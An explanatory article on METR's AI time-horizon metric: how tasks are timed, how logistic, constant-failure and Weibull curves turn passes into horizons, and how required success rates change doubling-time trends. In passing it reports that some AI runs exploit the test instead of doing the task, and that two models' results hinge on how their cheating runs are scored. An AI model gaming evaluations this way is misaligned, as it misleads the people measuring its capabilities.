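# How the required success rate and the definition of a pass change AI time-horizon trends

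## How a time horizon is measured and what counts as success

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. An AI with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours should pass about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

The time-horizon measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI systems with a focus on catastrophic risk. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed it because ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, are poor at comparing models released years apart. Early models fail nearly every problem in a hard benchmark, and later ones pass nearly every problem. The time a task takes a person has no upper limit in principle,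 so one scale can cover both GPT-2, a 2019 model that could do little more than continue a text, and systems that write whole programs. Forecasters plot horizons against release dates and extend the line to estimate when AI will handle projects that take a person a month.

Every time horizon depends on two choices. The required success rate is the share of attempts that must succeed, such as 50 or 80 percent. The pass criterion is the rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. Making either one stricter will generally shorten the horizon. It is less obvious whether this also changes how fast horizons grow, and a long-range forecast depends far more on the growth rate than on the starting level.

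### The tasks and the people who time them

METR's first task set, TH1, dates from March 2025 and has 170 tasks. The HCAST collection supplies 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. A second collection, RE-Bench, supplies seven machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. The remaining 66 tasks, called SWAA, are single steps that take between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. They are included to measure the oldest models, which score zero on almost all longer tasks.

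The TH1 task munge_data is typical of the middle of the range. The AI receives example files in two data formats and must infer the rules for converting one into the other, then write a Python script that does the conversion. The task's human time is 56 minutes.

These figures come mostly from paid contractors, whom METR calls baseliners. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Rein, a co-author of the paper, says in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that timing random people would reveal little because they don't do this work. For HCAST, the baseliners worked in the same computing environment as the AI while METR recorded their screens, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. Kwa and colleagues used more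 than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For 21 tasks, they had no usable attempt and relied on researchers' estimates.

When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For two people who need 30 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 75. Completion times have a long tail, and the geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the result.

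Failed human attempts do not count, which is harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues explain that many baseliners failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI, such as boredom, interruption or a payment scheme that rewarded giving up early. But dropping failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones, where often fewer than half of human attempts succeed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failures and found that AI horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent.

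Baseliners also start each task without prior knowledge of the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from METR's own code repository, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A human time of 56 minutes is therefore best read as the time a competent newcomer would need, such as a freelancer or new hire. A colleague who knew the project might need ten minutes.

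A time horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the AI spends on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its current measurements, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They take fewer actions, look up less and often write a program in one go. An AI with a two-hour horizon might finish work of that difficulty in twenty minutes.

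The task set has changed twice since TH1. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced it with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 are rated at eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. TH2 followed in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's updated capability results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. TH2 adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). TH1.1 needed a successor because the best models could do almost all of its tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described it as "nearly saturated".

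TH1 and TH1.1 both focus on software, and Rein gives three reasons for this in the AXRP interview. The dangers that most concern METR depend on skills in programming, cybersecurity and AI research, and developers put much of their effort into the same areas. The third reason is that a computer can check the answers. This matters for the pass criterion because only tasks that could be checked automatically could enter the set.

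### From a run to a pass or a fail

A run is one attempt by one AI at one task. The AI is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model execute commands, see their output and decide what to do next. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs of each model on each task, and METR now launches six. A run ends when the AI submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it may process.

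A scoring program then grades the result. On most tasks it returns only pass or fail, depending, for example, on whether the AI found the right file. Other tasks produce a score between 0 and 1 or a raw quantity such as a program's running time, and Kwa and colleagues convert these to pass or fail using a pass mark for each task. They set the pass mark at human performance, though human performance means something different in HCAST and in RE-Bench.

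HCAST gave its baseliners a target score, which determines both which human attempts count as successes and whether the AI passes, so the human time and the AI's result refer to the same standard of work. RE-Bench set no target and gave its baseliners eight hours to do as well as they could. Kwa and colleagues then set the pass mark at the average score of the people who worked between seven and nine hours. Because the mark is an average, some of these experts presumably scored below it. The experts also had AI tools to help them, which may have raised the mark.

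Partial progress usually counts for nothing under these rules. One eight-hour task in TH1 is to make a trading simulation run 30 times faster. If the pass mark is that 30-fold speedup, a run that reaches 20-fold scores the same as one that never starts, and a run that reaches 60-fold gets no extra credit. The rule makes sense because the test is whether the AI can do what the person did, and the person had to finish.

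METR's reviewers check runs in which the AI appears to have exploited the test instead of doing the task, and they may change the automatic score. In practice, passing therefore depends on a rule about cheating as well as a pass mark.

### The success curve

At this stage each model has a record of passes and fails, and each task has a human time. Models pass nearly all the short tasks and fail more as tasks get longer. METR summarises that decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians commonly use for yes-or-no outcomes:

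$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the AI passes a task, $t$ is the task's human time, and the function $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The fit estimates two values for each AI, its 50% horizon $h$ and its slope $\beta$, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, it depends on ratios of times rather than differences, so going from 10 minutes to 20 changes the bracket by the same amount as going from 5 hours to 10.

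For example, METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes on TH1, and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. These horizons imply a $\beta$ of about 0.81, using natural logarithms. For a task of 56 minutes, the length of munge_data, the bracket multiplied by $\beta$ is about 0.73, and $\sigma(0.73)$ is 0.67. The curve therefore predicts that GPT-5 passes about two in three runs at tasks of that length, and about one in four at eight-hour tasks.

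The fitting procedure finds the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Each task from a family of $n$ similar tasks gets weight $1/\sqrt{n}$, so that a dozen variations on a crossword puzzle do not dominate the fit. METR fits each model separately, so one model's results have no effect on another's horizon. METR adapted the method from item response theory, a branch of educational testing that estimates a question's difficulty from the answers of everyone who took the test, but it bases a task's difficulty only on how long the task takes humans.

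The formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that this assumption fails for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI.

Once the curve exists, any horizon follows from it. METR (2026), in a March post on its modelling assumptions, gives the human time at which the predicted success rate equals $p$ as

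$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $p = 0.5$, the bracket equals 1 and the result is $h$. With $p = 0.8$, the bracket equals one quarter, which reduces GPT-5's time horizon from 137 minutes to 25.

METR applies the pass criterion before fitting the curve and the required success rate afterward. Suppose GPT-5 writes a script for munge_data that converts nine records in ten correctly. The run fails if the rule demands perfect output but passes if the pass mark is 0.8. If enough results changed this way, METR would have to fit a new $h$ and a new $\beta$. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent changes only the point at which METR reads the curve, not the run results or either parameter.

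An 80% horizon is therefore not a separate measurement. In notes for METR on the metric's limitations, Thomas Kwa points out that the top and bottom of a two-parameter curve cannot be fitted independently. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the whole curve can become shallower, which can lower the model's 80% horizon even though it has not become worse at any task.

### Why the headline figure uses 50 percent

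A 50 percent success rate is an odd standard for useful work. Kwa acknowledges this in the same notes, saying that some tasks are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. The reasons for using 50 percent are mostly statistical. It is the midpoint of the curve, where item response theory also compares ability with difficulty, and the fit gives the 50 percent horizon directly as $h$, with no further use of the slope.

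Measuring a horizon at a very high success rate requires far more tasks, and almost none of them can be faulty. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, which is more than TH1.1 has in total. If 2% of the tasks were broken or unfair, no model could score above 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model would be zero. METR adds that the tasks would need to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long humans take. The 80% horizon was a compromise, and Kwa calls it "kind of an afterthought/robustness check".

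### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step turns a list of horizons into a trend. Kwa and colleagues take the models that were at the frontier when they came out, plot the logarithm of each horizon against the date on which the developer announced the model, and fit a straight line:

$$\log h_i = a + b\,d_i$$

where $h_i$ is the horizon of model $i$, $d_i$ its release date, $a$ the starting level and $b$ the growth rate. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and the doubling time is $\log 2 / b$. If horizons went from one hour to four hours in a year, that would be two doublings, and the doubling time would be six months. The same regression works for 80% horizons, with those in place of $h_i$.

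Repeating the whole calculation 10,000 times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs gives an uncertainty range for each estimate. The ranges are wide for any one model's horizon but narrower for the growth rate, because an unusually easy or hard batch of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction.

If a stricter standard divides every model's horizon by five, it subtracts $\log 5$ from every point on a logarithmic plot. The trend line shifts down but keeps its slope, so the doubling time doesn't change. The doubling time changes only if the stricter standard reduces newer models' horizons by a larger or smaller factor than older models' horizons.

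## What a higher required success rate does to the horizon, in theory

When the stricter standard is a higher success rate, the factor by which it shortens a model's horizon depends only on the slope of that model's success curve. To derive the factor, set the predicted success rate in the logistic formula to $p$ and convert it to odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t_p}\right)^{\beta}$$

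Here $t_p$ is the horizon at success rate $p$. Solving for $t_p$ gives METR's horizon formula, but the slope $\beta$ is easier to interpret in terms of odds. Halving a task's length multiplies the odds of success by $2^\beta$. The odds are even at the 50% horizon and four to one at the 80% horizon.

Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of two hours. Its odds of success are even at that length, and an 80% success rate requires odds of four to one. If $\beta = 1$, each halving of task length doubles the odds, so two halvings are enough and the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If $\beta = 0.6$, each halving multiplies the odds by only about 1.5, so it takes about 3.3 halvings. The task must then be about 10 times shorter, which puts the 80% horizon at about 12 minutes.

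Measured in doublings, the gap between the two horizons is

$$\log_2\frac{h}{t_p} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For an 80% success rate, the logarithm on the right is exactly 2, so the 80% horizon is $2/\beta$ doublings below the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is $3.2/\beta$ doublings below it, and the 99% horizon is $6.6/\beta$ doublings below it.

The average slope on the TH1 tasks is about 0.87 with the natural logarithms used here. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives it as "roughly 0.6", but that figure uses base-2 logarithms. The paper equates a slope of 0.25 with odds that change by a factor of 1.28 per doubling of task length, which is correct only in base 2. The gap is therefore 2.3 doublings, or a factor of 5, rather than the tenfold gap that a slope of 0.6 would give with natural logarithms. This is in line with the four- to sixfold gaps that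 Kwa and colleagues measured.

If two AIs have the same two-hour horizon, the one with the shallower curve does worse on shorter tasks and better on longer ones. At 15-minute tasks, an AI with $\beta = 0.6$ passes 78 percent of runs, against 89 percent for an AI with $\beta = 1$. At 16-hour tasks, it passes 22 percent, against 11 percent. Raising the required success rate reduces the horizon of the AI with the shallower curve more, because high success rates occur only on short tasks, where it is weaker.

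### When the trend lines stay parallel

If all models share one slope, each model's 80% horizon is the same number of doublings below its 50% horizon. The 80% trend line is therefore parallel to the 50% line, but lower. Requiring 90% or 99% success lowers the line further but keeps it parallel.

If the slopes differ, what matters is whether they drift with release date. The logarithm of each model's $p$-horizon is the logarithm of its 50% horizon minus a constant times $1/\beta$. A straight-line fit preserves that subtraction, so for the same set of models the growth rates obey

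$$g_p = g_{50} - s\,\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $g_{50}$ and $g_p$ are the growth rates of the two horizons in doublings per year, and $s$ is the yearly change in $1/\beta$, from a straight line fitted to $1/\beta$ against release date. For the 80% horizon, the formula is $g_{80} = g_{50} - 2s$. Slopes that vary between models without a trend make the 80% horizon noisier but do not change its growth rate. The formula is only approximate if the two fits use different models, as can happen when a model sets a record at 50% but not at 80%.

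Suppose the 50% horizon grows from one hour to 16 hours in two years. That is four doublings, or one every six months. The 80% horizon then depends on what happens to the slope:

| Slope β over the two years | 80% horizon at the start | 80% horizon at the end | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 15 minutes | 4 hours | 4 | 6 months |
| Falls from 1 to 0.67 | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 3 | 8 months |
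| Rises from 0.67 to 1 | 7.5 minutes | 4 hours | 5 | 4.8 months |

When the slope falls, $1/\beta$ rises by 0.25 a year and the 80% horizon grows by half a doubling less each year. The newer models are still much better at short tasks than the older ones, since their 80% horizon is eight times as long, but they have improved more on long tasks.

The slope can also fall because strong models occasionally fail easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on tasks far shorter than $h$. METR's post on modelling assumptions gives the example of a model that passes 90 percent of a set of tasks where the curve predicted 99.9 percent. The fitting procedure heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, so it produces a shallower curve, which raises the estimated 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. As models improve, more of a fixed task set becomes easy for them, so this distortion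 could lower $\beta$ over time even if their underlying reliability improved just as fast.

METR's evidence on slope drift is mildly reassuring. Its study of other domains found similar slopes for weak and strong models on METR's own tasks and on two sets of programming and mathematics problems. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and Video-MME, which tests video understanding, the slope weakened as models approached the maximum score. In METR's later tests on TH1.1, a single slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen task families better than separate slopes did. The slopes could still differ, because estimates from about 230 tasks may be too noisy for real differences to improve predictions.

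Even with a shared slope, the lines are guaranteed to be parallel only if difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian found that it barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Suppose it does not rise at all in that range, and that $\beta = 1$ everywhere else. Going from 50% to 80% success then takes two halvings of task length outside the flat range. For an AI with a 50% horizon of one hour, the first halving leads to 30 minutes, and the second has to come from below two minutes, so its 80% horizon is one minute. For an AI with a 50% horizon of four hours, two halvings lead to an 80% horizon of one hour.

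Between these two AIs, the 50% horizon grows fourfold and the 80% horizon sixtyfold. The 80% horizon grows more because it crosses a range of lengths where longer tasks are no harder. A forecaster who saw only the horizons might wrongly conclude that AI had suddenly become reliable. The real curve is not completely flat over that range, so the effect should be smaller.

Parallel growth also has to end if AI ever can handle tasks of any length. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI that can do everything human experts can, with at least X percent success, has an infinite X% horizon. An AI that passed 60 percent of runs at every task length would have an infinite 50% horizon but no 80% horizon. As AI approached that point, its success curve would flatten and the 50% horizon would grow faster than horizons at higher success rates.

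### From a gap to a delay

A forecaster usually wants to know how much later AI will reach the same task length at the higher success rate. If the trend lines are parallel, this delay is the gap between them in doublings, multiplied by the doubling time. With $\beta = 1$ the gap is two doublings, so the delay is 14 months at a doubling time of 7 months and about 7 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. With $\beta = 0.6$ the delays are 23 months and 12 months.

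The delay is the same for hour-long and month-long tasks, and it shrinks as progress speeds up. It depends on the doubling time during the wait, so using a past average will overestimate the delay if growth has since accelerated.

Level shifts therefore matter less for timelines than their size suggests. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) estimated that 80% horizons are roughly a tenth of METR's published figures, but described the effect on timelines as "just a level-shift" of no more than about a year. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or 14 months at the analysis's 4.3-month doubling time.

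Slower growth delays the arrival of long horizons far more than a one-time cut in the horizon does. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, an OpenAI model from 2024 with a 50% horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, is eight doublings away, which takes 4.8 years at their doubling time of 218 days. Halving o1's horizon adds one doubling, or 0.6 years. Making the doubling time twice as long adds 4.8 years.

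The same contrast applies to the required success rate. In the table above, the 50% horizon ends at 16 hours and would take another 20 months to reach month-long tasks. If the slope stays at 1, the 80% horizon reaches them 12 months after the 50% horizon. If the slope has fallen to 0.67 and both trends continue, the 80% horizon reaches them 31 months after the 50% horizon. Most of that extra delay comes from the 80% horizon's slower doubling, and the delay would be larger for longer tasks.

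### A constant failure rate

The logistic curve comes with no account of why AIs fail more often at longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed one. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, supposed that an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting minutes by how long the work would take a human. Its success rate then decays with task length like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

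$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

$S(t)$ is the probability that an AI passes a task that takes a human time $t$. The curve could have this shape if a task consists of many steps in sequence and failing any step fails the whole task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate. For example, if an AI has a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work, and the same for Tuesday's, it has a 25 percent chance of completing both.

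The ratio between horizons at success rates $p$ and $q$ is

$$\frac{t_p}{t_q} = \frac{\ln p}{\ln q}$$

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50% horizon. As a check, if three consecutive stretches each have an 80% success rate, the chance of completing all three is $0.8^3$, or about 51%. The 90% horizon is roughly a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/700. Each additional nine in the required success rate then divides the horizon by ten.

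Ord estimated that, at a 7-month doubling time, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about one year after the 50% horizon. He put the delay at two years for the 90% horizon, four for 99% and six for 99.9%. These figures are rounded up, and the 99% delay works out at 3.6 years. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that delay would be 22 months.

This model describes an AI by a single failure rate, with no separate slope that could change over time. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every success rate, so the trend lines have to be parallel. Ord offered this to explain why METR had found almost the same doubling time at 50 and 80 percent.

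But because the model has a single parameter, it predicts that every AI's 50% horizon is 3.1 times its 80% horizon, and the measured gap is larger. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in early 2025, METR's horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a factor of about 4. Ord considered that close enough given the noise. A typical factor of 4 to 6 across AI models is harder to attribute to noise, although METR obtained it from logistic fits, which can exaggerate the gap when AI models fail easy tasks.

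Ord informally compared the two curves by drawing exponentials over METR's published results for six AI agents. He judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic overall, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the exponential because it is the simplest survival curve and needs one parameter instead of two. He presented the result as suggestive and called for a formal comparison.

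METR's human contractors did not follow the model. About half succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, only 6 percent would have succeeded at 12 hours, but more than 20 percent did. People may be better at noticing and repairing earlier mistakes, in which case a wrong step need not ruin the task. Ord also raised a less interesting explanation, that the results pool people of different ability. Weaker people fail early, so the successes on longer tasks reflect the stronger people, and the pooled curve falls more slowly than any individual's.

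The same pooling can occur with a single AI if some kinds of task are riskier per minute than others. Suppose half of an AI's tasks have a half-life of 20 minutes and half have one of three hours. It then passes 46 percent of one-hour runs overall. If the overall failure rate were constant, it would pass the square of that, 21 percent, at two hours. It would actually pass 32 percent, because nearly all the successes come from the tasks with the longer half-life. The failure rate could therefore be constant on every task without being constant in the overall curve.

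The step-by-step explanation also has limits outside software. METR's study of other domains found almost no relation between a video's length and how hard it was for AI to answer questions about it. For the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini, this held even when METR counted only the parts of the video needed for the answer. A longer video does not necessarily require more steps, and where human time doesn't track the number of steps, there is no reason to expect a half-life.

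### A failure rate that changes during the task

Gus Hamilton tested the constant rate by fitting a more flexible curve to METR's runs. The Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how machines wear out and how long patients survive, lets the failure rate rise or fall as time passes. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, its success curve is

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

If $k = 1$, this is Ord's model. If $k$ is above 1, failure becomes more likely as the work goes on, as with a machine part that wears out, and if $k$ is below 1, it becomes less likely. With $k = 0.6$, for instance, the failure rate two hours into a task is 24 percent lower than one hour in.

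In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord reported Hamilton's results and abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were mostly near 0.6, and Ord was persuaded because every one was below 1 by a statistically significant margin. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him because, as he noted, a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

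As Ord pointed out earlier, pooling safe and risky tasks would also push $k$ below 1, even if the AI never recovered from a mistake. The result therefore does not show whether the AI recovers from mistakes during a run. Finding out would require data on when runs fail, but the success curve is based only on whether they passed and how long the task takes a human.

For humans, Hamilton estimated $k$ at about 0.37. A person would then be more successful than an AI with the same 50% horizon at very long tasks and less successful at very short ones. If both had a horizon of one hour, the curves predict that the person would pass 22% of eight-hour tasks and the AI 9%.

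The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is $1.64/k$ doublings, so the trend lines are parallel if $k$ stays constant, just as they are if the slope of the logistic curve does. Ord reports that $k$ changed little as models improved. Nearly all the progress came through the other parameter, which lowers the failure rate throughout the task. This supports parallel trends without relying on the logistic curve. Every horizon grows by the same factor if progress stretches the success curve along the time axis without otherwise changing its shape, whatever that shape is.

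Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in late 2025, had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected its $k$ to be closer to the human value. But Hamilton's estimate of its $k$ was similar to those for other AIs. This puzzled Ord and made him cautious, though he suspected noise, since there is little data on any single model.

The choice of curve has a modest effect on the horizon at an 80% success rate and a large one at 99%. With a Weibull curve and $k = 0.6$, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon, compared with 1/69 for a constant failure rate. With a logistic curve, it is 1/99 if $\beta = 1$ and roughly 1/2,100 if $\beta = 0.6$. The table applies these curves to GPT-5, starting from its 50% horizon and choosing $\beta$ and $k$ so that the logistic and Weibull curves also match its 80% horizon.

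| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic, β = 0.81 | Weibull, k = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | 44 min | 25 min | 25 min |
| 90% | 21 min | 9 min | 8 min |
| 99% | 2 min | 29 seconds | 14 seconds |

The logistic and Weibull curves agree closely as far as 90% and then differ by a factor of two. The gap can be much larger when each curve is free to fit the whole record of passes and fails. Ord reports that Hamilton's Weibull fit gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the logistic fit does. The logistic fitted the data slightly better, but Ord slightly favoured the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance. His broader conclusion was that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

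The human estimate is a good reason not to take the Weibull curve literally at high success rates. With $k = 0.37$ and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, the curve implies a 99% horizon of about a twentieth of a second for a skilled person. It can describe success on tasks of minutes and hours well and still be useless for tasks that take seconds.

### Horizons at 99 percent

METR publishes no 99% horizons, and they would be hard to measure. The GPT-5 figures of 14 to 29 seconds fall within the range of the SWAA tasks, of which there are only 66. An AI that consistently fails just one of them, perhaps because the task is faulty, can score at most about 98.5% on the set, which is below the required 99%.

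Sampling error helps explain why METR (2026), in the January notes on the metric's limitations, asks for about 300 tasks in each band of task length. With 300 independent tasks and a true success rate of 99 percent, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, which is barely small enough to distinguish 99 percent from 98 percent.

A 99% horizon may not exist. The logistic and Weibull curves both approach 100 percent success as tasks get shorter, but a real AI may have a small chance of failing any task, however trivial. METR tried a version of its model with success capped at 99.5 percent, a figure inspired by research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one time in 100. With $\beta = 1$, that cap halves the 99% horizon, from 1/99 of $h$ to 1/198. With a cap of 99 percent, no task is short enough, and the 99% horizon is zero. Either cap changes the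 80% horizon by only a few percent.

METR nevertheless expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50 and 80 percent, because those two are "very similar". This would follow if the success curve kept its shape as models improved, and Hamilton's stable $k$ is some evidence that it does. But under the growth-rate formula, any drift in the logistic slope affects the 99% growth rate 3.3 times as much as the 80% growth rate. If the 80% horizon took 10 percent longer to double than the 50% horizon, a difference well inside METR's margin of error, the 99% horizon would take 43 percent longer.

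A minimum rate of careless errors, even on trivial tasks, could separate the trends further. While an AI's error rate on trivial tasks stays above 1 percent, its 99% horizon remains at zero however fast its 50% horizon grows. Once the error rate falls below 1 percent, the 99% horizon would rise from zero and for a time grow faster than the others. METR's expectation is a reasonable default for success rates near 80 percent, where a small drift has small effects, but at 99 percent it is an extrapolation that METR's current tasks cannot test.

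## Horizons measured at 50 and 80 percent

METR first compared the growth of the two horizons directly in March 2025, in the original version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Using 13 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213.

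The 95 percent confidence interval for the 50% doubling time ran from 171 to 249 days, so the one-day difference is well within the uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the choice of success rate had little effect on the long-run trend. The horizons themselves were much shorter at 80%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, but its 80% horizon, the longest of any model they tested, was only about 15 minutes. They took this to mean that a model that sometimes succeeds at hard and varied tasks may still be unable to do moderately difficult ones reliably.

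A later version of the paper drops one model from the count and extends the series to OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Kwa and colleagues now estimate a doubling time of 207 days at 50 percent, with an interval of 166 to 240, and 204 days at 80 percent. The 80 percent horizon now grows slightly faster than the 50 percent horizon instead of slightly slower, as one would expect if the true rates were equal and the measured difference was noise.

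Still, a six-year average is a weak test of whether the trends have recently separated. Six years contain about ten doublings. If the ratio between the two horizons had grown from 4 to 8 over that time, the 80% horizon would have doubled one fewer time than the 50% horizon. Its doubling time would have been about 235 days, which is inside the original interval. The actual comparison is somewhat more sensitive than this calculation suggests, because both horizons come from the same runs and share many of their errors. But GPT-2, the oldest model, strongly affects the fitted line and provides little information at 80%, because METR's estimate of its 80% horizon rounds to zero seconds and the shortest task in TH1 takes one second.

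### Horizons by model

Comparing individual models shows more clearly when a gap might have opened. The table lists leading models for which METR estimated both horizons. The last column gives the slope $\beta$ implied by the ratio, using the rule that the gap in doublings is $2/\beta$.

| Model | Release | Task set | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | TH1 | 36 s | 10 s | 3.6 | 1.08 |
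| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | TH1 | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 | 1.01 |
| o3 | April 2025 | TH1 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | TH1 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max † | November 2025 | TH1 | 2 h 53 min | 32 min | 5.4 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | TH1 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | TH1.1 | 3.5 min | 37 s | 5.7 | 0.80 |
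| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | TH1.1 | 3.6 min | 34 s | 6.4 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | TH1.1 | 4 min | 29 s | about 8 | about 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | February 2026 | TH1.1 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected † | February 2026 | TH1.1 | about 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 | about 0.6 |

Daggers mark rows that do not match the others in their group. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 50% figure comes from METR's January 2026 recalculation and the 80% figure from its announcements in late 2025. The corrected row for Opus 4.6 uses a later version of the analysis than the other TH1.1 rows. The remaining TH1 values also come from several dates, but the values differ little between dates. METR's January recalculation changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon from 59 to 56 minutes and GPT-5's from 137 to 138 minutes.

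On TH1, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon was close to 4 in both 2022 and early 2025. It had passed 5 by August 2025 and was nearly 11 for Opus 4.5. The rise is less clear on TH1.1, where the ratio was already about 6 for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 8 for Claude 3 Opus in 2024. The ratio grows from 4 to 10 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet on TH1 and Opus 4.6 on TH1.1, but some of that growth may come from the change of tasks.

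The early TH1.1 ratios are unreliable. The 80% horizons of the two GPT-4 versions are 34 and 37 seconds, but the SWAA tasks stop at 30 seconds and the HCAST tasks start at about one minute, so hardly any tasks fall in between. Kwa and colleagues also found that success rates drop abruptly from one collection to the other. A smooth curve fitted across that drop could easily put the 80% horizon at 30 seconds or at a minute.

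Two models, Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4, set a record in 2025 at 50 percent but not at 80 percent. Grok 4 reached 1 hour 50 minutes at 50 percent in July. According to tdo, the best 80 percent horizon before GPT-5 was still the 20 minutes of o3 and Claude Opus 4, both released before Grok 4. A forecaster who follows the best model at each success rate is therefore sometimes following different models.

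The table also omits some of the best models. METR warns that its capacity is limited and that it skips some notable releases. After a May 2026 update, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those with no estimate. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol are missing from the table because their horizons depend heavily on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated.

### Do the two trends match?

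Dividing the days between two models' releases by the number of doublings between their horizons in the table gives a rough check on the doubling time at each success rate. This method uses only two models at a time, so it is much noisier than METR's regressions, but it keeps the task set fixed.

| Models compared | Task set | Doubling time at 50% | Doubling time at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1 | 163 days | 166 days |
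| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 | TH1 | 135 days | 223 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | TH1 | 173 days | 245 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 119 days | 322 days |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | TH1.1 | 133 days | 159 days |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | TH1.1 | 138 days | 155 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | TH1, then TH1.1 | 96 days | 156 days |

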